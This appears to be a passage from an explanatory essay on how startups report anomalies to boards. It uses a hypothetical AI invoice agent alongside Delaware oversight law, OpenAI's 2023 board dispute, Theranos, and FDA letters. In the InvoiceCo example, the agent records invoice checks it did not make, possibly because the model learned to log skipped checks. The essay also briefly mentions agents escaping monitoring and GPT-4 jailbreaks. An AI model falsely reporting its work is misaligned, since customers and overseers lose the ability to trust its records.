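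The fitness tracker company Fitbit is a closer example. Shareholders alleged that it had misrepresented how accurately its devices measured heart rate, and that it knew of the problem from internal tests and customer complaints before it went public in June 2015. The case settled for $15 million. But Fitbit sold its device on the promise that it could measure heart rate, and its shareholders could sue as a class. If it had been a private company that said nothing about accuracy, the same test results would probably not have led to a lawsuit, and Dyck and colleagues would have had no case to count.

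The 88% increase therefore can't be applied directly to anomalies. If 60% of founders with investor-controlled boards kept quiet about an odd result, an 88% increase would put the figure for founder-controlled boards at 113%, which is impossible. Silence may already be so common that founder control of the board can't increase it much, or it may depend so much on the individual founder that board control makes no difference.

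Still, weak monitoring plausibly makes both fraud and silence more likely. A director who asks to see the test records makes it harder to invent results or leave them out. Founders who would never commit fraud may still keep quiet, since that takes less nerve than forging a customer list. Founder control could therefore increase silence by a smaller proportion than it increases fraud, yet account for many more cases of silence.

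However, investors on the board may have mixed feelings about telling a new investor about the anomaly. Existing investors are usually among the victims when founders forge the accounts, but they may benefit if the founders leave the 6 runs out of a pitch, because the new round closes at a higher price. If investors controlled the board, InvoiceCo's directors would probably hear about the anomaly sooner, but it is much less clear that the fund investing the $40 million would hear about it too.

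Staying silent about a problem can also lead to fraud. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of Silicon Valley founders prosecuted between 2000 and 2023. According to the abstract, their deceptions became more elaborate as the gap widened between what audiences expected and how the company was really doing. At 6 failures in 1,000, the gap at InvoiceCo is small. But if the engineers can't fix the agent and a large customer asks for proof that it checks every invoice, the founders may end up defending a claim they no longer believe.

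Employees are often a slow check on that process. The University of St. Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down*, which summarizes research on startup fraud, reports that pressure and repeated dismissal of their doubts may at first silence employees. They tend to report only after technical failures, misleading claims and harm to customers have accumulated, so a single odd test result would probably not prompt an engineer to report.

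### The case for venture investors

In the older view of venture capital, investors monitor companies unusually actively. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder-Friendly?* describes how they put their own people on boards, invest in stages and replace founders who can't run a growing company. In a 2003 study of 213 investments, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that contracts often tied control to results, so that investors took over if the company did badly and founders kept more power if it did well. Few shareholders in listed companies have this much influence.

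Investors also have reasons to use it. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Lyu and Shen, 2023) found that venture firms cheated by a startup made fewer new investments and became more careful. *Disciplining Delegated Monitors* (Tian, Udell and Yu, 2015) studied venture firms that failed to prevent fraud at companies they took public, and Dyck and colleagues report that the market penalised those firms. A venture firm may therefore lose more from a fraud than the founder does, though the data in that study end in 2005.

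Some of the evidence in *Venture Fraud* supports this view. Compared with founder-controlled boards, investor-controlled boards had about 115 fewer frauds per 100,000 company-years, and boards with shared control had 33 fewer. The drop of 115 can't apply to an average startup, because the overall average is only 67, but it makes sense that fraud is lower where investors have more control. Venture investors seem to be decent monitors when they have the votes, but they have them less often than they used to. *Venture Fraud* cites work by Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko, who found that investors controlled 60% of boards after the second funding round in 2003 but only 25% in 2013.

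In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, the law professors Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley argue that the monitoring view gets investors' motives wrong because investors want more risk than founders do. A founder with almost everything in one company might prefer a safer, smaller success, but that does little for a fund that depends on a few enormous ones. Investors therefore encourage founders to take big risks by letting them sell some shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles and expect a soft landing if it fails.

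This bargain could encourage silence or candour, depending on which founders it protects. Take the founder who gains from silence as long as the chance of a serious fault is below 24%. If investors ensured that this founder kept $20 million after a failed round instead of $5 million, the threshold would drop to about 15%, because the founder would lose less by admitting the problem. But if the founder would also get $20 million after a hidden fault had ruined the company, the threshold would rise to about 26%. Investors who want candour should be generous to founders who fail openly, but not to those who hid the reason. The study of second chances gives little reason to think that investors make this distinction.

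Innovation may still justify loose control. Venture funds back fewer than 0.25% of new American businesses, but venture-backed companies made up more than 47% of those that went public between 1995 and 2018. Alexander Platt, another law professor, argues in *Unicorniphobia* that critics exaggerate the dangers of large private startups and that forcing them onto the stock market could also do harm. Wansley disagrees in *Taming Unicorns* and would open these companies to more trading and disclosure. Their shares barely trade, so short sellers and analysts have little to gain from exposing misconduct.

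Platt's side has a good point when investors bear the losses. Dyck and colleagues accept that investors may do best by giving up control to get into better deals, and at these rates of fraud they often will. This defence, like the one for skimping on due diligence, is weaker when customers bear the losses.

### What data would settle the question

A good study of AI startups would need a record of anomalies that doesn't depend on what founders choose to report. An outside testing firm could run the same tests on AI products from many companies, give each company its results, and later ask directors and investors, in confidence, what they had heard about those results. The sample should include AI products from companies without venture money, such as self-funded firms and divisions of large corporations. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether venture finance makes a difference or people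 just dislike reporting bad news.

Researchers could also compare how often founders disclose anomalies found before and after a funding round closes. Whether an anomaly turns up six weeks before closing or six weeks after is largely luck, provided the testing schedule doesn't change. If founders disclosed 40% of the anomalies found before closing and 60% of those found after, pressure from the round would be the obvious explanation. Researchers would need about 100 anomalies in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably. They would also have to record how many tests each company ran, since a founder who expects bad news can postpone testing until the money arrives.

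## Deciding what to tell the board

More fraud is detected at startups whose founders control the board, but all directors can act only on what they are told. InvoiceCo needs a rule for when an odd test result goes to the board. It should agree on the rule before such a result appears, because a founder about to close a round will tend to prefer a high threshold. A workable rule has five steps: record the result, try to reproduce it, estimate how often it happens and how bad it could be, set a deadline for explaining it, and report it to the board if it is still unexplained by then.

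### From an odd result to a report

The threshold for recording an anomaly should be close to zero. If a tester can't explain a result within an hour, it should go into a log that all the engineers can read, with the date, model version, inputs and number of runs. Engineers can close an entry later, but nobody can delete one. The number of runs is easy to forget, but without it a reader can't tell whether 6 false records came from 1,000 runs or 100,000.

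Reproducing a result costs money, so InvoiceCo might reserve this step for results that affect payments, permissions, records or the software that monitors the agent. Its engineers run each of the 6 invoices another 50 times. A random fault that affects 0.6% of runs would appear about twice in the 300 runs, while a fault triggered by those invoices would appear far more often. They get 2 false records, so the fault is real and probably doesn't depend on those invoices. If they had found none, they could have concluded little, because a random fault at that rate has a 16% chance of not appearing in 300 runs. Engineers shouldn't close an entry as "could not reproduce" unless the rerun was large enough to find the fault, which here means about 500 runs.

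The engineers then estimate the harm. The agent handles 50,000 invoices a month across all customers, so a false-record rate of about 0.2% to 1.3% (the 95% interval) means roughly 110 to 650 false records a month, with a central estimate of 300. Suppose one invoice in 200 is wrong, and each wrong invoice costs the customer $8,000 if nobody catches it. If the agent skips checks at random, one or two wrong invoices a month get through, costing about $12,000. But the agent may skip the difficult invoices, which are also the most likely to be wrong. If it skips checks ten times as often on wrong invoices as on correct ones, the cost is about $115,000 a month, or $250,000 at the top of the interval.

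The estimate depends more on the unknown cause than on the uncertain rate, so the company should set its thresholds by the worst cause that the engineers can't yet rule out. InvoiceCo could simply log anything that could cost customers less than $10,000 a month, and tell the board within a day about anything that could cost them more than $500,000, injure someone or help the agent escape its monitoring. The false records fall between these thresholds, so they would get a deadline.

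American nuclear regulation has a deadline of this kind. Under eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, a federal rule, companies that build or supply nuclear plants must evaluate a deviation that could be a serious safety hazard within 60 days of discovering it. If they can't finish in time, they must send the regulator an interim report that describes the deviation and says when the evaluation will end. The report goes through a director or responsible officer, so somebody senior hears about the problem while the cause is still unknown. The regulator's list, NRC's *Part 21 Reports*, includes one such report from January 2026 about a relay at the FitzPatrick plant in New York.

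The deadline runs from discovery, so a manager cannot gain time by declining to confirm the problem. A supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation must tell its customers within five working days of realising this. InvoiceCo builds on another company's model, so it may also be unable to evaluate an anomaly.

A 60-day deadline would be too long for InvoiceCo, whose round closes in 42 days. With a two-day deadline, the board would get a stream of reports about timeouts that engineers were about to fix. Two weeks is a reasonable compromise, but the deadline should be shorter if somebody is about to rely on the agent by signing a closing certificate or launching a new version. Only the board should be able to extend the deadline. The company also has to define "explained", or engineers under pressure will accept the first plausible theory. A strict test is whether engineers can use the explanation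 to make the fault appear and disappear.

### The note and a softer version

After two weeks, InvoiceCo's engineers have theories but haven't found the cause. The head of engineering sends this note to all five directors at once. The chief executive may add comments but not edit it.

> **Checks that the agent recorded but did not make**
>
> Two weeks ago we ran the agent on 1,000 test invoices, and in 6 runs it recorded a check that it had not made. We ran those 6 invoices another 300 times in total and saw it twice more. We do not know the cause. It may be a timeout in our own software, which we could fix in days. Or the model may have learned to record checks that it skips, which could take months to fix, and we would have to doubt its other records too. The agent handles about 50,000 invoices a month for customers. At the test rate it would make about 300 false records a month, but the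 true figure could be from 110 to 650. We are comparing live records with the server logs and will have a count on Friday. We estimate that customers lose about $12,000 a month if the agent skips checks at random, and up to $250,000 if it tends to skip them on wrong invoices. We have not told customers or the new investor. The round closes in four weeks, and our pitch says that the agent checks every invoice. We ask the board to decide this week what to tell them. We will report again in two weeks, whether or not we have found the cause.

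The same facts could also reach the board like this:

> **Product quality update**
>
> The agent completed 99.4% of runs successfully in our latest tests, above our 99% target. The team noticed a few logging discrepancies and is working on a fix. No customer has reported a problem. We will tell the board about any material developments.

| First note | Softer version | What the directors miss |
|---|---|---|
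| 6 false records in 1,000 runs | "99.4% of runs successfully" | They have to subtract to find the failures |
| Checks that the agent did not make | "Logging discrepancies" | "Logging" suggests that the work was fine and only the record was wrong |
| Cause unknown | "Working on a fix" | Engineers usually need a cause before they can fix anything |
| 110 to 650 false records a month | "A small number" | The scale of the problem in live use |
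| Live records not yet compared with the logs | "No customer has reported a problem" | Customers can't see a false record, so they wouldn't report one |
| The pitch, the new investor and the closing date | Nothing | The reason to decide this week |
| Another report in two weeks | "Any material developments" | Management will decide whether they hear more |

A lawyer could defend every sentence of the softer version. A chief executive who believes the timeout theory might also write it in good faith, because they would see the 6 runs as a logging problem. That is a good reason to let the engineers write the note.

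### Where the news gets stuck

Most companies have no such note, and news of an anomaly reaches the board through managers and summaries. A rare fault hardly changes a summary score. If InvoiceCo's board sees a quality index that averages ten measures, and the false records lower one of them by 0.6 points, the index drops by 0.06. Directors would need to see the worst results as well as the average.

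Managers also like to know the cause of a problem before they report it. This is usually a good habit, since a board can do little about a problem nobody can explain, but it delays reports of the anomalies that are hardest to explain. Each manager on the way up may drop a few findings that seem minor. If findings go through the head of engineering, the chief executive and whoever assembles the board papers, and each passes on 70% of what they receive, about a third of the findings reach the board.

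Some employees worry about what happens to people who speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, while the researchers said the dismissals would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whoever is right, an engineer at another company who reads about the dismissals may well put off reporting an odd test result.

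Lawyers worry that a note saying "we do not know the cause" may turn up in a lawsuit years later, and that the new investor's lawyers can read the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. So a careful lawyer may suggest a phone call instead. This protects the company if nothing goes wrong, but if customers lose money, the directors will have no record showing that they dealt with the problem.

### Directors who also work for a fund

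Suppose one of InvoiceCo's two outside directors is a partner at the fund that led its Series A. That director owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, but also works for the fund and its limited partners. These interests usually align, but they may conflict in a new round. A high share price helps the fund raise its own money, while InvoiceCo might be better off with a lower price and an investor who knows about the fault.

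Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many American company disputes, examined a similar conflict in the *Trados* case (2013). Directors from venture funds had approved a $60 million sale that left the common shareholders with nothing. The court found that the directors had a conflict of interest, but ruled the deal fair because the common shares were already worthless.

The fund will probably learn whatever its director learns. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the same court explained that when a director is understood to represent a shareholder, the shareholder is generally entitled to the director's information. Contracts can restrict this access, and the company can withhold legal advice about a dispute with the fund. The fund must keep what it learns confidential. If it sells some of its own shares in the round without disclosing the 6 runs, it may face the same fraud rules as a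 founder who does so.

The director can't just tell the new investor about the false records, because the information belongs to InvoiceCo. A director who wants the investor to know can argue for disclosure at the meeting, ask for the argument to go in the minutes, refuse to sign a written consent to the share sale and, as a last resort, resign. Most investors would ask questions if a director resigned without explanation four weeks before closing.

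Lawyers usually remove legal advice from board observers' papers, because sharing it with outsiders can end the privilege that keeps it out of court. InvoiceCo can send the engineers' note as an ordinary business document and keep the lawyers' advice in a separate one, so that observers still see the facts. Observers generally owe the company no duty of loyalty, so telling them does not replace telling the directors.

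### What Delaware law expects of directors

Directors can also get into trouble over problems they were never told about. Most venture-backed American startups are Delaware companies. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* (1996), directors of Delaware companies can be personally liable for poor oversight if they never tried to set up a system for bringing serious risks to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

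The leading example, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell, a privately held ice cream maker. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* reports that a listeria outbreak in early 2015 killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workers. Blue Bell then needed a rescue financing that heavily diluted its shareholders, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

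Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but they chose whether those reports covered food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk so central to the business. The American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* quotes the court as saying that directors must "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable board-level monitoring system. The court didn't find the directors liable, but it let the lawsuit go ahead.

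The duty is easy to satisfy. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) explains that shareholders must show bad faith, which means directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored red flags. WilmerHale's *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019) adds that courts don't judge in hindsight how well a monitoring system worked. If InvoiceCo's directors adopted the five steps and engineers still missed a serious fault, the directors would almost certainly not be liable.

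It is less clear how far the duty applies to a startup whose main risk is its model. An analysis on JD Supra, another legal site, concludes that courts will expect more from boards whose products could affect public health or safety. The Court of Chancery took that view of Boeing in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. A startup whose model drives cars or reads medical scans is in much the same position as Blue Bell. A startup whose AI agent checks invoices is in a different position, because no law requires the agent to check them and the court has been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any specific law.

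This duty therefore poses little risk to InvoiceCo's directors and offers little benefit to its customers. Only shareholders can sue over a breach, on the company's behalf, and a startup's shareholders are mostly founders, employees and funds. Shareholders normally get board minutes by using their legal right to inspect company records, but startups commonly ask employees to waive that right, and funds mostly rely on the inspection rights in their contracts. The duty may matter more to senior staff. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must report red flags in their own areas to the board or their superiors. If InvoiceCo's head of engineering counts as an officer, the duty may require them to send the note.

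### OpenAI's board in 2023

The best-documented dispute over what an AI company told its directors took place at OpenAI. The evidence applies only loosely to venture-backed companies, because a nonprofit's board controlled the business. Fortune (2025) points out that these directors owed no duty to investors in the for-profit arm, so they could dismiss the chief executive without warning Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer.

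OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left.

One of them, Helen Toner, gave a long account of the affair in May 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024), Toner said that nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She also said that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", so they could not judge how well those processes worked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an example from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved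 three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Nathan Labenz, an outsider who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, had a similar impression of how little reached the board. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he describes later finding that the board had not tried the model and did not know about its jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Of these complaints, his comes closest to describing an anomaly that failed to reach directors.

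More evidence came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026). Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

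Altman rejected this picture on the stand, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, had replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist in 2024. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact, and that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024), which quotes their reply and mostly sides with Toner, accepts that the ChatGPT lapse would not have been egregious on its own, since nobody foresaw the reaction.

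Taylor and Summers relied heavily on an outside review by WilmerHale, the law firm that wrote about Blue Bell. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The review produced no written report, according to a New Yorker investigation described by Tech Brew, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

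The jury didn't settle the matter either, because it found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

WilmerHale's review and the directors' accounts are easier to reconcile than the two sides suggest. The review's finding concerns why the board dismissed Altman. The directors could have acted because they no longer trusted him, and the false information they say they received about safety processes could be one reason they lost that trust. The published summary doesn't cover whether that information was accurate.

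The witnesses have their own interests. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and Murati now runs a competitor. But Murati wanted Altman to stay in 2023, which makes her testimony harder to dismiss as a grudge. The directors probably did lack important information, since several people in different positions say so. It is harder to judge from outside whether Altman meant to mislead them.

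These directors had enough votes to remove the chief executive, and no fund had appointed them, yet they say they learned about a major product from Twitter. Taking board seats away from founders would therefore not be enough to keep a board informed. Toner also recalled that Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). With a dated log, the directors could at least have counted the explanations they had accepted and checked a few.

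### Why the board shouldn't hear everything

AI models do odd things constantly, and a board that receives a report on each one will soon stop reading them. Suppose InvoiceCo's engineers log 200 anomalies a month and the board meets every two months. If directors spend 20 minutes on them, they have three seconds for each of the 400. Some would skim past the 6 false records, and others might spend all 20 minutes on an agent that once answered an invoice in Portuguese.

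Too much reporting also makes it harder to hold managers responsible. A chief executive who sends the board 400 entries can later say, truthfully, that the serious one was among them. Engineers who know that every entry goes to the directors may log fewer anomalies, which would do more damage than an unread report.

These are good reasons for having thresholds, but thresholds let managers decide which anomalies the board hears about. Directors can check those decisions with little effort if each set of board papers includes four numbers: how many anomalies engineers logged, how many they explained, how many are past their deadline and how old the oldest one is. A sudden drop in the number logged just before a funding round would be worth asking about.

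An outside director could also pick 20 closed entries at random and ask an engineer to go through them. If engineers had wrongly closed one entry in ten, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one wrongly closed entry. The review would take an afternoon, and the director would need enough technical knowledge, or a good enough adviser, to recognise a bad explanation.

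## Biotech cases: Theranos and undisclosed regulator letters

A director can sample an engineering log only if the company keeps one and the founder lets outsiders read it. Theranos, a blood-testing startup in California, had many records of its machines failing, but its directors and investors heard about the product mostly from the founder. The company's troubles began with odd test results that staff reported and managers explained away, and it later became famous for fraud.

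### What the laboratory staff saw

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In 2009, when the company was nearly out of money, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, then Holmes's partner, guaranteed a line of credit and became its president. In late 2013 Theranos began testing patients at Walgreens pharmacies, running some of the tests on its own machine, the Edison.

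Much of what outsiders know about the laboratory comes from the two criminal trials. *USA V. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025) is the appeal ruling that upheld both convictions. Balwani's lawyers reprinted the ruling, as amended in December 2025, in the *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition.

Before testing patients' blood, technicians ran a sample with a known value through each machine. A machine failed quality control if its reading fell outside an accepted range. Erika Cheung, who joined Theranos straight from college, estimated that about one run in four failed. Technicians did not use failed machines on patients, but Cheung came to doubt the ones that passed too.

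A single failed quality-control test is a safety anomaly. The cause could be a stale chemical, a careless technician or the machine itself. Theranos could check whether its Edison machine was at fault by testing the same blood on ordinary laboratory machines. Mark Pandori, a laboratory director, made this comparison and saw large differences. Theranos used other manufacturers' machines for the proficiency tests that regulators require, although it was testing some patients on the Edison.

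Staff told Holmes and Balwani about these problems at the time, but the two executives dismissed the problems or blamed something other than the machine. In 2016 a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed two years of quality-control data and told Holmes that the machines had apparently never worked properly. Holmes blamed the way the laboratory was run. Das disagreed, and Theranos voided every patient result the Edison had produced.

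Balwani argued on appeal that Cheung's opinion of the machine's accuracy was expert testimony, which the court should not have accepted from an ordinary witness. The judges disagreed, comparing the Edison to a model of toaster that keeps burning the bread, which anyone can see is faulty. Directors likewise needed no medical training to ask what share of controls failed, or to recognize that the answer was alarming.

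### What investors saw

Theranos raised more than $700 million from late 2013 to 2015, according to the SEC's (2018) complaint against Balwani. Investors typically met Holmes, watched a demonstration and received a binder with a slide deck, financial projections, flattering press articles and reports on work with drug companies. In one slide, Theranos claimed to run "any test available in central laboratories". Its own analyzer, the Edison, ran about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's menu. For the rest, Theranos used other manufacturers' machines, some modified, or sent the blood to outside laboratories.

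At a failure rate of one in four, an investor who watched ten honest quality-control runs would have had a 94% chance of seeing at least one fail. But Theranos staged its demonstrations. Staff put a visitor's blood near a Theranos machine, which ran a dummy program while they tested some of the samples elsewhere on another company's equipment. InvoiceCo wouldn't need to stage anything, because a short, honest demonstration usually won't reveal a fault that occurs 0.6% of the time.

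Holmes admitted putting the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough on reports that praised the technology. She then told Walgreens that the reports were the drug companies' own independent validation. Representatives of the companies testified that the companies had not validated the technology or allowed the use of their logos. Pfizer had asked Theranos technical questions, and Pfizer's representative found the answers evasive. Pfizer and Theranos had no meaningful business together after 2008. Investors saw an apparent endorsement from Pfizer, whose real opinion would have put many of them off. Those who relied on that endorsement in place of their own due diligence were relying on a forgery, which a phone call to Pfizer might have exposed.

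The financial claims were just as inaccurate. Balwani projected over $100 million in revenue for Theranos in 2014, but according to the SEC, the company recorded little more than $100,000 that year.

### What the directors asked

According to the complaint, Holmes handled relations with the board, and she and Balwani were the company's only senior managing executives. Neither the complaint nor the appeal ruling records any director asking for quality-control data. James Mattis, a retired general who joined the board in 2013, testified that he had believed the company ran its tests on its own machines, and that he learned of the problems from the press. He also told the jury that the armed forces had never used the Edison on a battlefield. Several investors had come away thinking they had, and asking Mattis might have corrected that belief.

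Bad news reached Theranos's directors at least twice. In *Bad Blood*, the journalist John Carreyrou recounts that two senior employees warned the board in 2008 about exaggerated revenue forecasts. The directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, then changed their minds after she talked to them for about two hours. Years later a young employee, Tyler Shultz, described the quality-control failures to his grandfather George Shultz, a director and former secretary of state. The elder Shultz believed Holmes. By then she held more than 99% of the votes, so the directors could not have removed her, but they could have resigned or asked an outside laboratory to test the machines.

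### Investors who declined

Some investors did check Theranos's claims. Carreyrou describes an early meeting with MedVenture Associates, a venture firm that specialised in medical technology. Its partners asked detailed questions about how the device would work, and Holmes left when she couldn't answer them. Google's venture fund also declined to invest. Bill Maris, who ran it, said in 2015 that the company's explanations had been too vague to follow, so a colleague went to a Walgreens for a blood test. Staff there wanted to draw blood from a vein, which seemed inconsistent with the promise of a few drops from a fingertip.

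The test cost the fund almost nothing, and it probably worked because Theranos didn't know who the customer was. The SEC alleges that when the company knew a potential investor was taking a doctor's order to the pharmacy, Holmes had employees remove from the order any tests that Theranos could not do with a fingertip sample. An investor in InvoiceCo could copy Google's approach by sending invoices through an ordinary customer's account.

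### What the juries decided

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors in late 2013 | The jury could not agree | Guilty on all three counts |
| Fraud on three investors in 2014 | Guilty on all three counts | Guilty on all three counts |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on patients, four counts | Not guilty on three; prosecutors dropped one | Guilty on all four |

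The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. He also ordered them to repay $452 million between them, of which $397 million was for twelve investors and the rest for Walgreens and the grocery chain Safeway. The Supreme Court has since refused to hear Balwani's appeal, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports. Holmes and the company settled the SEC's civil case without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Fortune (2018).

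These convictions were for deceiving people, and a founder who merely stayed quiet about failed controls would have been much harder to convict. The appeal judges noted that prosecutors could prove the lies about revenue, the army, Walgreens and the drug companies without evidence that the machine was unreliable. Rule 10b-5 and similar laws mostly punish misleading statements, so without those lies prosecutors would have had to rely on what Holmes claimed about the machine.

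### Whether venture finance was to blame

Defenders of Silicon Valley object that venture firms had little to do with Theranos. Aran and Packin quote the writer Sebastian Mallaby, who argued that nearly all its money came from "technology outsiders", and the historian Randall Stross, who wrote that the Valley's most experienced investors saw the red flags first.

The objection is largely right. The Walton, Murdoch, DeVos and Cox families alone put in about $475 million, roughly two-thirds of the $700 million. Some venture investors did take part. Draper Fisher Jurvetson had backed the company early on, and Chris Lucas, who invested in late 2013, ran a small venture firm. But Theranos is poor evidence that professional venture investors encourage founders to hide bad results, and the two firms that asked technical questions or tried the product reflect well on such investors.

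The rich families nevertheless behaved much like the hurried venture funds that Aran and Packin criticise. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos investment, testified that they were careful not to upset Holmes by checking too much because they feared losing their place in the round. This fear arises whenever investors of any kind compete for a private company's shares and the founder can choose among them.

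A founder with a choice of investors can keep approaching new ones until one fails to spot a problem. If each investor has an 80% chance of spotting it, and ten investors judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will miss it. Those who spot it decline to invest and have little reason to warn the next investor. Theranos's money came disproportionately from people who knew little about blood tests, perhaps because those who knew more had already declined.

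The case is therefore evidence against private fundraising in which a dominant founder faces few checks. Venture finance is the most common kind of such fundraising, but the case can't show whether venture-backed founders hide more than other founders do.

### What drug companies left out

Few founders stage fake demonstrations, while many more companies issue statements that are true but incomplete. Drug companies offer a rare chance to measure how much such statements omit. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. For years, the public usually saw these letters only if the drug later won approval, so companies could describe them to investors in their own words.

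FDA staff could read both the agency's letters declining to approve drugs and the companies' press releases about them. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) covers all 61 applications that first received such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. According to The Rheumatologist, the study used only the first letter for each application and counted two uses of the same drug separately. The researchers split the letters and press releases into single statements, sorted these into 7 subjects and 64 narrower topics, and checked which statements matched.

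| | In the FDA's letters | Matched in a press release | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 | 86% |
| Statements on safety | 150 | 22 | 85% |
| Statements on efficacy | 191 | 30 | 84% |

In 11 cases the company issued no press release. Of the 50 releases that companies did issue, 13 matched nothing in the letter. Companies were more forthcoming about what would delay the drug. When a letter asked for a new clinical trial, the company's release mentioned the request in 19 of 32 cases. But seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this in its release.

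These percentages somewhat exaggerate how much investors missed. The count treats a minor request for data the same as a serious risk, and nobody expects a press release to repeat a technical letter line by line. Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, note that several of the researchers worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the debate over publishing the letters. The result on deaths is harder to excuse, though it is based on only seven letters.

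Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review an application at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such refusals, and 35 of the 644 reasons for them.

Neither study compares companies by how they were financed, so they don't show that venture money makes a difference. They do suggest that selective disclosure is ordinary corporate behaviour, even in an industry where a regulator holds the full record. If InvoiceCo's founders gave the new investor an upbeat summary of their tests, they would be doing roughly what many drug companies did.

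### The regulator publishes the letters

In 2015 RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation, reported that Lurie saw three ways to improve disclosure. Companies could publish the letters, they could write fuller press releases, or the FDA could publish the letters itself, which would probably require new regulations.

Ten years later, on 10 July 2025, the FDA released more than 200 letters. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, point out that most were already public, since the drugs had later won approval. A second release that September was more important because it contained 89 letters about drugs that were still under review or that companies had withdrawn. The FDA promised to publish new letters promptly from then on, with trade secrets removed and company names left in. One of its stated aims was to ensure that companies gave investors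 complete information.

Fierce Biotech reports that the FDA paused the policy in April 2026, and that a law firm acting for an unnamed company had challenged it, asking for fuller redaction and more say for companies. The FDA resumed publication in July with 14 letters. According to PharmaVoice, some were so heavily redacted that whole sections were unreadable. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause. But by 2 December the FDA had posted two letters from November, to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor Therapeutics.

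Opponents of publishing the letters have a legal argument and a practical one. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told a conference that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. RAPS's *Expert* raises the concern that publication could hinder discussion between companies and the regulator. The practical objection would matter for AI too, because engineers may write less frankly if they expect their reports to be published.

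Nobody appears to have repeated Lurie's count since 2025, so it is unclear whether press releases have become more complete, but companies do have more reason to be careful. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns that investors can now compare a company's account with the regulator's and may sue over the difference. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, advises companies to write each press release assuming that investors will soon read the regulator's letter. AI startups don't face this pressure, because no regulator sends them letters that could later contradict their pitch.

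### How a trial handles one unexplained event

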